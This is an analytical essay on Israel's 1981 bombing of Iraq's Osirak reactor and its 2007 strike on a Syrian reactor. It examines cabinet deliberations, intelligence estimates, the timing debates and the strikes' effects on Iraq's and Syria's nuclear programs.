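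The Israeli cabinet discussed bombing the reactor in October, while the technicians were still away. On 14 October Begin favored an attack but wanted more talks with France and the United States first. Shortly afterward, Ford writes, Israel's ambassador in Washington told Begin that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That amount would contain about 28 kilograms of uranium-235, just above the IAEA's threshold of 25. Begin called an emergency meeting, and the cabinet voted 10 to 6 in favor of destroying the reactor in principle.

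Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer opposed the strike because they feared it would damage relations with the United States, according to Time's 1981 report *Attack*. Other opponents feared for the new peace with Egypt or accepted expert advice that the reactor was unsuitable for making a bomb. Yadin, a former military chief of staff, threatened to resign, according to a book excerpt on the history site Weapons and Warfare.

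The same excerpt lists Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Mossad, and Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, among the opponents, as does *Striking Osirak*, an opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post. Both men pressed Begin to call off the strike when the immediate danger seemed to be on hold. Agriculture Minister Ariel Sharon, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and Rafael Eitan, the military chief of staff, supported it. Begin was also defense minister by then. His predecessor in that post, Ezer Weizman, had asked the air force in 1977 to study a long-range attack, but he had since resigned and now opposed the raid.

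Lewis saw Begin again on 17 December and told him that the United States had no hard evidence of an Iraqi plan to build weapons, though the program exceeded Iraq's apparent needs, and that a hasty attack would badly set back the prospects for peace. Begin thanked him but said he was still deeply worried that diplomacy was failing. Lewis urged Washington to let him update Begin every two or three months and to brief the incoming Reagan administration. Neither side raised the subject at that level again. The Wilson Center essay *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent, though no statement by Begin confirms this.

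### How soon Iraq could have had a bomb

According to Time, an intelligence report in autumn 1980 suggested that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Advisers who opposed the strike thought 1985 was the earliest plausible date. Later accounts mention estimates of five to ten years.

This spread exists partly because analysts asked different questions. The CIA memorandum considered what Iraq could do if it rushed. By diverting the French fuel, Iraq might have a bomb that an aircraft could carry as early as 1981, although 1983 or 1984 was more likely. Diverting the fuel would require Iraq to end international safeguards or violate them conspicuously. Producing enough plutonium for one weapon would take at least two years of running the reactor around the clock, and Iraq could not hide the operation. But the analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to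 try to build a weapon before the late 1980s.

American officials warned, however, that in four or five years Iraq might depend less on foreign suppliers and Israel might find an attack harder, both politically and militarily. They gave this warning well before Begin publicly claimed that Israel was running out of time to act.

The fastest route to a bomb in these estimates did not require running the reactor. Bombing the reactor would not destroy fuel stored elsewhere, though it would remove France's reason for sending more. The raid was better suited to blocking the plutonium route, which was slower.

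American experts seem to have largely shared the forecast that Begin acted on. Lewis told him in December 1980 that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about the state of Iraq's program and differed only slightly about when it could produce a bomb. The two governments disagreed mainly about how much risk Israel should accept while diplomacy continued.

### The postponement and the raid

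Begin set the attack for 10 May 1981, the day of the deciding round of France's presidential election. Shimon Peres, the leader of the Labor opposition, found out and wrote Begin a secret letter urging him not to go ahead. Time reported that Peres expected the Socialist François Mitterrand to win and saw signs that Mitterrand would make the reactor militarily harmless. In a secret memo that Ford quotes, Peres also warned Begin that a strike could backfire because "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst".

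Begin postponed the raid, and Mitterrand won. On 26 May, however, the new French foreign minister announced that France would honor the previous government's agreements. Peres had been right about the election, but the result he hoped it would bring now looked less likely. Begin had never much trusted French assurances.

The military plan was well advanced by then. Planners had rejected a commando raid because it would require more than 200 people and probably kill some of them, along with Iraqi guards and foreign scientists. They considered using older F-4s with precision weapons but worried that bad weather would interfere with the guidance. They settled on new F-16s dropping unguided bombs, because the planes' navigation systems and range suited the distance. According to Ford, the pilots practiced for nine months by diving at an Israeli radar dome that looked like the reactor.

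On Sunday, 7 June, eight F-16s and six F-15 escorts left Etzion air base in the Sinai. They flew for an hour and a half at about 100 feet to avoid radar. The F-16s each carried two 2,000-pound Mark 84 bombs and dropped all sixteen in less than two minutes. Fourteen hit within 30 feet of the center of the reactor. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. All the aircraft returned.

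The cabinet had approved the raid in October, but Ford says that Begin limited the choice of date to himself, Sharon and Shamir. Begin summoned the other ministers to his home on the afternoon of 7 June and told them at 5:15 that the planes were on their way. Time reported that one of them assumed the target was in Syria because Israel was then threatening to destroy Syrian missiles in Lebanon.

The Begin doctrine may be older than Begin's public declaration of it after the raid. Ford writes that Begin told his cabinet in late 1977 that no hostile state in the region could be allowed to threaten Israel with nuclear weapons. The Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* instead traces the doctrine to his approval of the raid. The earlier date fits Weizman's request to the air force, also in 1977, which shows that Israel was considering force long before the reactor was near completion.

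### Would bombing a running reactor have poisoned Baghdad?

Lewis had no doubt that Eitan and Sharon had been warning Begin since December about the fallout from a later strike. He also understood that Washington agreed with Israel that the reactor was essentially ready to run as soon as France shipped the remaining fuel and technicians installed it. The National Security Archive's introduction calls the start-up date disputed. Lewis thought Begin's claim of a very narrow window was credible to anyone who accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi nuclear capability within one to three years was intolerable.

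The physicist Richard Wilson inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982 and published his account in *Nature*. He rejected the claim that attacking the reactor once it was running would have spread fallout over Baghdad.

The reactor's size gives some support to his view. The amount of radioactive material in a core depends on how much power the reactor produces and how long it has run. Osirak was rated at 40 megawatts of heat, just over 1 percent of the roughly 3,000 that a large power station's reactor produces. Bombing it soon after start-up would have released even less material, because iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, takes about a month of steady running to approach its maximum, and cesium-137 accumulates for decades. An attack could still have contaminated the site and endangered people nearby, but the danger would have grown gradually over the weeks and months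 after start-up.

Wilson's objection weakens the public justification for the raid more than it weakens the explanation for its timing. Begin could have believed the warning. Even if he doubted it, he could have expected the world to blame Israel for any radioactive release, so he would still have had a reason not to wait.

### Did the election set the date?

Israelis voted on 30 June, 23 days after the raid, and many people immediately suspected that Begin had bombed the reactor to win the election. Ford calls domestic political pressure Begin's "primary impetus". Inflation had passed 120 percent in 1980, and Ford writes that Begin trailed Peres in the polls in May 1981. A poll taken in the week of the raid showed Begin's approval up by five points, and Likud won the election.

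Polling reported at the time suggests that Begin needed electoral help less than Ford implies. Likud trailed Labor 14 percent to 44 percent in January but led 38 to 33 in a poll taken before the raid, according to Time. The magazine credited the recovery partly to Begin's tough stance on the Syrian missiles. Ford is also unreliable on the political background, describing Israel in 1981 as mired in the first intifada, a Palestinian uprising that began in 1987.

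The timing is a stronger objection to the electoral explanation. When the cabinet approved the raid in October 1980, the election was not due until November 1981. Ford himself says that Israel originally meant to strike in October 1980. Electoral advantage therefore cannot explain why Begin wanted to destroy the reactor, although it could have influenced his choice of June. The raid was also politically dangerous, because Begin would probably have lost the election if it had failed and Israeli pilots had been killed or captured in Iraq.

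In a different version of the charge, *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, claims that Begin struck when he did because he expected to lose the election and thought a Labor government would not attack in time. Peres had just asked him in writing not to strike, so the fear was reasonable. On this account, Begin's chance to act might end with the election on 30 June, even if the reactor did not start operating that summer.

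Lewis wrote two days after the raid that electoral considerations "were not totally absent", but he put more emphasis on the wish to send Syria a message about its missiles. The vote and the expected arrival of the fuel both gave Begin a reason to act soon, so their influence is hard to separate. A firm date for the fuel would help. If it was not due until September, for example, the election would explain a raid in early June much better than the fuel would.

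### Declining power or loss aversion?

The order of events fits declining-power theory well. While the reactor was unfinished, Israel lost little by waiting. Its chance of destroying the building was not falling and had probably risen, since it now had F-16s and trained crews. Any delay through diplomacy or sabotage was therefore worth having. Once start-up was close, a later strike seemed likely to have much worse consequences, and Israel attacked. If Lewis was right about the shelved plan of September 1980, the strike date also moved with the start-up date, as the theory predicts.

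One explanation in the academic literature also accounts for Israel's choice of target. Saddam had an army of 190,000 men with 2,200 tanks and some 450 aircraft, yet Israel attacked a single building instead of trying to weaken Iraq as a whole. According to this explanation, Iraq could not easily convert its power from one use to another. The nuclear program was especially inflexible because Iraq could do little with it until it produced a weapon. Israeli leaders could therefore treat the reactor as a separate problem, try to delay it, and bomb it before the program became more useful to Iraq.

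This explains why Israel attacked so narrowly and why it first tried to delay Iraq's program. It explains the exact timing less well, because starting the reactor would not have given Iraq a usable weapon, only the means to begin making plutonium. The expected consequences of attacking a running reactor explain the deadline better. The account also relies partly on 2014 and 2018 interviews with Israeli participants, who may have remembered the process as more orderly than it was.

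The case for loss aversion starts with Begin's family history. His parents and most of his family died in the Holocaust, and the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, quoted by Ford, believed that this shaped his actions more than anything else. According to *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, Begin saw Saddam as Hitler and the reactor as a new version of the Final Solution. He may therefore have regarded an Iraqi bomb as a certain and unbearable loss, and taken a serious diplomatic risk to avoid it.

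Much of this language reached the public after the raid, when Begin had to defend the attack. In September 1981, a cabinet statement he drafted called it an act of rescue, according to the JTA's *Israel Condemns the IAEA for Decision to Suspend Technical Aid*. In Lewis's account of the earlier conversations, Begin was emotional and frightened, which is consistent with the Holocaust explanation. But in that account he also asked about fuel shipments and French intentions, and doubted that he could rely on foreign promises.

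Even if Begin thought about the Holocaust constantly, that alone would not show that loss aversion drove his decision. He may have learned from it that leaders who threaten to destroy Jews mean what they say. If so, he would have thought Saddam more likely to use a bomb, and could have decided to strike by an ordinary expected-value calculation. Distinguishing the two explanations would require Begin's private estimates of the danger, and no record of them is available.

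The diplomatic risk is also less clear evidence of desperation than it first appears. The raid came three days after Begin had met Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who then faced accusations that he had known about it. The United States joined the Security Council's condemnation and suspended a delivery of F-16s, but resumed deliveries within months. Some of Begin's ministers had expected serious harm to relations with Washington, but Israeli military intelligence had judged that the political consequences would be minor. If Begin accepted that judgment, he did not see the raid as a desperate gamble, and his willingness to strike does not need a special psychological explanation.

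The loss-aversion account also has trouble explaining Begin's opponents. Peres and Yadin presumably also regarded a region without an Iraqi bomb as normal and wanted to keep it that way, so they shared Begin's reference point. They disagreed with him about how much time remained, whether Mitterrand would help, and how much a strike would harm Israel. Prospect theory can still describe the disagreement if his opponents saw a break with Washington as the certain loss and Begin saw the Iraqi bomb that way. A historian would have to show that this framing mattered by finding ministers in the October 1980 minutes who agreed on the odds and the harm but still voted differently.

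## What the 1981 strike did to Iraq's weapons program

Peres had warned Begin that a strike could push Iraq toward the bomb, but for ten years it seemed to have done the opposite. Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade, and many Western officials came to agree, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq. They were most shocked by a vast effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

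After the American invasion of 2003, historians could also study captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, and Iraqi scientists published memoirs and gave interviews. This evidence suggested that the reactor was less dangerous than Israel had believed, but that Saddam's intentions were at least as bad.

### What the reactor could have produced

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year differed by a factor of eight. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) lists estimates of 8 kilograms from Israel, 4 from France, 2 from the Iraqis and 1 from the CIA. At those rates, reaching the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold would have taken one, two, four or eight years. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise the output to 10 kilograms a year, but doubted that Iraq could build one unnoticed.

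Keeping plutonium production secret would have been the harder problem for Iraq. Reiter writes that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required workers to move radioactive uranium rods weighing up to 20 kilograms in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. Production would also have required extra fuel, which only France supplied, so France could have stopped it by withholding shipments.

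Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could get around the inspections. It had already kept inspectors out for several months after Iran's 1980 attack, saying the building was unsafe, and it could use a wartime blackout to blind the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on during the 1980 closure and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But Iraq had agreed to admit French technicians only until 1989, after which it might have had a running reactor and experienced staff, with fewer foreigners watching. That was a reason to worry about the 1990s, but Begin feared a bomb much sooner.

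Israel may also have overestimated the danger from the French fuel. Before the October 1980 vote, Begin heard that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. According to Reiter, France had sent about 12 kilograms, which would contain some 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the IAEA's threshold.

### The secret program

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), a history of the Iraqi program based on new Iraqi sources, makes the best-known case against the raid. She concludes that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In her view, the most important of these mixed effects was that Iraq intensified its efforts.

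According to the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Saddam was already interested in a bomb before 1981, and Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better plutonium reactor outside international inspection. But *Making Difficult Problem Worse*, a 2010 opinion piece by the same author, says that before June 1981 Iraq had no organization, staff or budget dedicated to getting nuclear weapons. It began a determined effort three months after the raid.

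That September, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and should build it in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

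Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The size of the increase is uncertain. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, put the later staff at 12,000, according to the History News Network, but a former weapons inspector who had worked with him came to think that Hamza exaggerated. The raid also cannot account for all the growth, since Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran.

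The money did not produce quick results. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) reports that in 1985 the scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. They eventually blamed an agency run by his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the program. The program began to make progress only after Kamil ignored a rule against seeking help from abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries.

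### How close Iraq was by 1991

The technical details suggest that Iraq was still years away from building a weapon at the time of the Gulf War, although Brookings' *Saddam's Bomb* says it was "perhaps only months away." In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and could have produced enough for three a year by 1997.

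Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a bomb. As Reiter notes, they still had to master the explosive lenses that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction, and make the weapon small enough to deliver.

Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq as being on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the war interrupted it, but the estimate in her later essay implies that Iraq was still several years from a bomb in 1991, ten years after the raid. In that essay, she writes that Kamil's claim in autumn 1990 to be on the threshold of acquiring weapons was untrue, and that Iraq would most likely have succeeded in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

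### The case that the raid bought time

France declined to rebuild Osirak, and Iraq never replaced it. In 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a secret plan for a plutonium reactor, but abandoned it around 1988 without getting beyond theoretical studies. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, argued in 2004 that by closing the plutonium route the raid forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, and that the difficulties of enrichment explain why it had no bomb by 1991. Ford also credits the raid with giving Israel at least five to ten years free of an Iraqi nuclear threat.

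How much the raid gained depends on how useful the reactor would have been. Tamsett assumed it could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times Israel's estimate. If inspectors would have caught Iraq diverting plutonium, Iraq could not have used the reactor to build a bomb even without the raid. Reiter adds that even with enough plutonium, Iraq probably would not have had a weapon by 1991 because it had trouble designing one.

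Still, a delay can be valuable even if the target never gives up. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a war, a coup or a change of policy ends the program. A five-year delay then has a 23 percent chance of lasting until such an event, and a ten-year delay has a 40 percent chance. In Iraq, Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the war and the inspections that dismantled the program. Nobody in Israel could have predicted that in 1981, but a government may reasonably value a delay without knowing what will happen during it.

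Defenders of the raid also cite the captured recordings. Saddam's recorded remarks about nuclear strategy stop for seven or eight years after the attack, according to *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents*, a 2012 Israel Hayom column by the former Israeli ambassador Dore Gold. Gold infers that Saddam's obsession with the bomb subsided. But Saddam was funding a secret weapons program during those years, so he may have kept quiet to protect its secrecy rather than because he had lost interest.

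The raid left Iraq further from a weapon, but it also made Iraq's progress harder for Israel and its allies to track. Before the raid, foreign technicians and inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site. Afterward, the ruined reactor helped conceal the new, secret program, the historian Avner Cohen argues in an article quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is the Success of Israel's Attack on Osirak a Myth?*.

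### What Saddam wanted the bomb for

Delaying an Iraqi bomb was worth more to Israel if Saddam meant to start a war under its protection than if he wanted it only to deter attack. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, use the captured records to argue that his aims were mainly offensive. He expected Israel to answer any Arab advance with a nuclear threat. An Iraqi bomb would cancel that threat and allow a long conventional war, in which the Arab states could use their larger populations to retake the land Israel had captured in 1967.

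Saddam told military officials in 1978 and senior party members on 27 March 1979 why he wanted a nuclear weapon. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), he said at the second meeting that Iraq should press the Soviet Union for a single weapon and hold it in reserve while Arab armies advanced. The essay calls him an amateur strategist who never worked out how to supply an army on a distant front, or why Israel would hold back its own weapons. But it notes that poor planning did not stop him from invading Iran and Kuwait.

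The recordings show that Begin had reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, but not that Iraq was about to build one. Saddam wanted to get a weapon from Moscow, which suggests that he did not expect his own scientists to produce one soon. That would fit Braut-Hegghammer's account of a program without much direction.

Saddam's aims also fit Fearon's model, since he wanted the bomb to gain freedom to fight over territory.

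### Evidence from other attacks

Researchers have compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Strikes made during a war between states were less effective, because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. The most successful attacks came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when they are also hardest to justify in law.

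That evidence supports the claim that the raid delayed Iraq's program, but it can't show by how much. There are few peacetime cases, and governments presumably attack when they expect to succeed, so the results may not apply to the strikes they decided against. Measuring a delay also requires estimating when the target would have had a bomb without an attack, and historians dispute that estimate for Iraq.

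Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, whereas one that has mastered the whole process can recover quickly and has more reason to finish. Iraq fits this hypothesis poorly. Its program was disorganized and depended on foreign suppliers, so Iraq should have been fairly easy to discourage, yet it responded by spending billions on it.

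### Iraq without the raid

The strike's effect is the difference between what Iraq did after 1981 and what it would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Iraq might have run Osirak under inspection for years without trying to build a weapon, in which case the raid made matters worse. Or it might have used the reactor to train its scientists and then started a secret program later in the 1980s, in which case the raid may mainly have changed when the program started and which technology Iraq chose.

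The strongest evidence that the raid mattered is that Saddam freed Jafar and set him to work within three months of the attack. The report of the American-led search for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion also says that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled" Iraq to turn to secret enrichment (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2005).

Even if Osirak had survived, Saddam could well have ordered a secret weapons program during the war with Iran, which began nine months before the raid and lasted until 1988. He had talked about using a bomb against Israel since at least 1978, and he had other reasons to want one, including the war. Reiter accepts that successful inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to work in secret, but he thinks the raid made this happen sooner.

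Better evidence would be Iraqi plans from before June 1981 for secret enrichment or a second reactor. Detailed plans with a budget would suggest that the raid only sped up what Iraq already intended to do. The testimony of Iraqi scientists is less conclusive. Some say no weapons program existed before the raid, but scientists who worked for Saddam have an obvious reason to describe their early work as peaceful and to blame Israel for what followed.

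The raid probably delayed any bomb made with plutonium from Osirak and led Iraq to make a serious attempt to enrich uranium sooner. It is uncertain whether Iraq was closer to a weapon in 1991 than it would have been without the raid.

### Why a bad result does not make the decision irrational

Suppose the chance of an Iraqi bomb after a raid was 20 percent if Saddam reacted mildly and 50 percent if he redoubled his efforts. If Begin thought the two reactions equally likely, he would expect a 35 percent chance of a bomb after a raid. If he put the chance without a raid at 60 percent, bombing the reactor made sense, even though he knew it might provoke Saddam. If he put it at only 30 percent, he would expect a raid to make a bomb more likely.

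Saddam's reaction cannot show which of these forecasts Begin held. Sensible gambles sometimes fail, and luck can rescue a foolish one, as it arguably did here when Saddam invaded Kuwait. But the way Begin formed his forecast can be criticized. He had Peres's written warning, and his own intelligence chiefs opposed the raid. If he considered the risk of a backlash and judged it smaller than the danger from the reactor, his decision could be rational even if the judgment was wrong. If he refused to consider that risk, he made the decision poorly, regardless of how the raid turned out.

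## Syria's reactor in 2007: Washington declined, Israel struck

In 2007 the American and Israeli governments studied the same photographs of a Syrian reactor and reached opposite decisions about bombing it. Osirak offers no such comparison, because only Israel was considering an attack in 1981.

Much of the evidence comes from officials who took part and later published their own accounts. By then they knew that the raid had succeeded without starting a war, which makes caution look worse than it did in June 2007.

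### The photographs

By 2001, US intelligence agencies had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, and they came to think the contacts had begun around 1997. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria, and satellite images showed a large building near the Euphrates. An official said in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that the building's exterior was already complete and showed no sign of a reactor's power supply, ventilation or cooling. Michael Hayden, CIA director in 2007, said in Ynet's interview *Ex-CIA director* that it looked like a Walmart from the air.

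In early March 2007 Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out, and copied files from his computer, including some three dozen color photographs taken inside the reactor building. Makovsky (2012) based this account in *The Silent Strike* on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, but the German magazine Der Spiegel placed the theft in London.

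The pictures showed a concrete reactor vessel under construction, with a steel lining and vertical tubes in the top for fuel and control rods. This was the layout of a gas-graphite reactor, the type that Iraq had first asked France for. The tubes were arranged much like those of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and no other country had built a gas-graphite reactor in 35 years. Some photographs were taken before Syria hid the building's resemblance to Yongbyon with thin outer walls and a false roof.

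The CIA matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to its satellite images. Its experts suspected that someone had altered the lettering on a truck in one picture, but they found the rest authentic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the CIA had what Hayden called "a poor record" on weapons programs in countries along the Euphrates, so he asked analysts who had not worked on the case to argue that the building was something else. They concluded that it was either a reactor or a fake one.

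The IAEA later estimated the reactor's power at 25 megawatts of heat or more. By the usual rule of thumb, that would yield about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the amount the agency considers enough for a possible bomb. Hayden publicly estimated that the reactor could make enough for one or two weapons a year. In *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis doubted it could make enough for two, since the CIA put Yongbyon's output at about 6 kilograms.

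### What "low confidence" meant

Hayden told President George W. Bush that he had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor and low confidence that it was part of a weapons program.

"Low confidence" referred to the amount of direct evidence, as the CIA had found no reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium and no team designing a warhead. Hayden explained in the Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011) that he had still told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons program, because the CIA could think of no other use for it. The reactor had no power lines and was a poor design for research.

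The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had told others he worded the briefing to discourage a strike. Hayden denied this, saying, "that's not what intelligence does." Whatever he intended, the label gave opponents of a strike a strong argument.

The missing reprocessing plant perhaps should not have mattered so much. Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) that he couldn't see why its absence reassured anyone, since the CIA might not have known where to look. The agency had failed to recognize the reactor itself until Israel produced photographs. Syria also had no use for a reprocessing plant until the reactor had run long enough to produce spent fuel, so the lack of one in 2007 was weak evidence of what Syria planned to do later.

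### Bush's options

Bush's first instruction to his intelligence chiefs was "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." The two goals conflicted because checking the evidence meant telling more people.

Hayden recalls several options. The United States could give its evidence to the IAEA, but officials expected Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to delay the inspectors while he hid the equipment. Commandos could attack the reactor, but they might be captured or be unable to carry enough explosives. B-2 bombers could destroy the building, but the CIA's analysts expected Assad to respond with all-out war. The intelligence agencies preferred an ultimatum. Washington would publish the photographs, give Assad days or weeks to dismantle the reactor, and bomb it if he refused. But he could use that time to take hostages from among the roughly 7,000 Americans in Syria.

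Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to bomb the reactor as a warning to Syria, North Korea and Iran. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice opposed him. She feared a war with Syria and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, whose 2006 war with Israel had lowered her opinion of the Israeli military. She also wanted to protect talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference. Defense Secretary Robert Gates remarked, half joking, that every administration got one preemptive war against a Muslim country and this one had already fought one.

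Woodward described Cheney as a "lone voice." Four officials who took part in the discussions, including Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, disputed his account in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011). They wrote that some of them had favored an American attack and others an Israeli one. Both accounts could be accurate, because Woodward was describing a meeting of Bush's most senior advisers, and the four mostly worked one level below them.

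That meeting took place on 17 June in the White House residence, which kept it off Bush's public schedule. Hayden remembers Bush concluding that the reactor was "not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this." In his memoir, Bush recalls telling Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program.

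Better intelligence could have met the objection in the memoir, but no intelligence about a half-finished program could have met the one Hayden remembers, that the threat was not imminent. Preventive strikes are by definition aimed at threats that are not yet imminent, so if Bush meant this objection literally, he was ruling them out in general. He probably did not mean it literally, since the ultimatum he chose on 12 July was meant to carry a threat of force.

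The failed intelligence on Iraq in 2003 made Bush demand stronger proof about Syria and made it harder to win support for another war. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) adds that intelligence officials were unwilling to cooperate in another major military operation based mainly on their work. But Iraq also gave officials reason to worry about discovering a weapons program too late. Abrams and colleagues point out that in 1991 the world learned it had badly underestimated how close Saddam Hussein was to a bomb.

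The plan for an ultimatum failed because it depended on revealing Israel's evidence. Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July to explain the plan, and Olmert rejected it. He thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running.

### Olmert, Barak and the deadline

When Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, showed Olmert the photographs on 8 March, Olmert had promised to destroy the reactor as soon as possible. He preferred that someone else do it, so in Washington on 19 June he urged Bush to bomb the site, which would punish Assad and warn Iran. He said that Israel would attack if the United States did not.

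Nobody knew exactly how soon Syria could start the reactor. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalled in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that in the spring it was a few months from running. In early August Syria finished the pipeline and pump house for the cooling water, the last construction visible by satellite. US analysts then assumed that Syria could start the reactor at any time, though they expected weeks or months of testing first.

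Israeli officials feared that bombing a running reactor would contaminate the Euphrates. Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, told the cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not poison the river. His claim has some support because, as at Osirak, the danger would have grown only gradually after start-up. Barak wanted to wait so that the army's northern command could prepare for Syrian retaliation and avoid a repeat of the 2006 war in Lebanon.

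Olmert suspected that Barak had another motive. An official inquiry into the 2006 war was due to report around the end of the year and would probably criticize Olmert. He thought Barak hoped to use the report to force him from office and then lead the operation himself. Makovsky presents this as Olmert's suspicion and offers no independent evidence.

Planners prepared a large air strike, a smaller one and a ground raid. The army, Mossad and the foreign ministry wanted the attack to draw as little attention as possible. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the army thought he might not retaliate if Israel avoided humiliating him by claiming credit. Israel's silence would leave him what officials called a "zone of denial." Dagan had similarly argued to Hayden that if Assad went to war over the reactor, he would be admitting that he had built it in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty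 and hidden it even from Russia.

This plan was incompatible with Bush's ultimatum because publishing the photographs would have warned Assad of an attack and humiliated him before it began. Abrams asked what would then stop Assad from putting a kindergarten next to the reactor.

The security cabinet, the group of ministers that must approve any action likely to lead to war, met about six times in five weeks. On 5 September it voted for the strike, with only Avi Dichter abstaining. Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni then approved the smaller air strike for that night.

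### The raid and the silence

Four F-15s and four F-16s took off just before midnight on 5 September. They flew up the Mediterranean coast and along the Syrian-Turkish border while Israel jammed Syria's air defenses, and dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor before 1 a.m. The bombs killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

Syria's state news agency said that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land. About three weeks later, Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. Syria blew up what was left of the reactor on 10 October, buried the debris and put up a new building on top.

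Israel's military censor restricted reporting on the raid for several weeks, and Bush declined four times to comment at a news conference on 20 September, as Hersh recounts in *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria*. Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice persuaded Bush to stay silent. The administration published its evidence on 24 April 2008, over Israeli objections. By then it judged that the risk of Syrian retaliation had fallen, and it hoped the disclosure would push North Korea to account for its nuclear programs.

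Assad put mobile missile units on high alert but did not fire. Hayden later conceded that Dagan had been right and his own analysts wrong. Still, Assad might have held back even if Israel had announced the raid, since he had also avoided fighting Israel directly in 2006, when it was openly at war with his ally Hezbollah next door. He did not respond after Washington released the photographs either, but by then seven months had passed and Israel still had not claimed the raid.

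Silence may also have reduced the diplomatic backlash. Foreign governments barely criticized the attack, in sharp contrast to 1981, and had little information on which to comment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*.

The secrecy made it much harder to establish what Israel had bombed. The IAEA first received information about the site in 2008, after Syria had cleared it. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency regretted both the delay and the use of force before it could investigate.

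### What inspectors found

IAEA inspectors visited for a day in June 2008 and took samples containing graphite and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria claimed the uranium came from Israel's missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' form and distribution. It also found that the pumps and pipes suited a 25-megawatt reactor and did not fit Syria's claim that they had supplied a water-treatment plant. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

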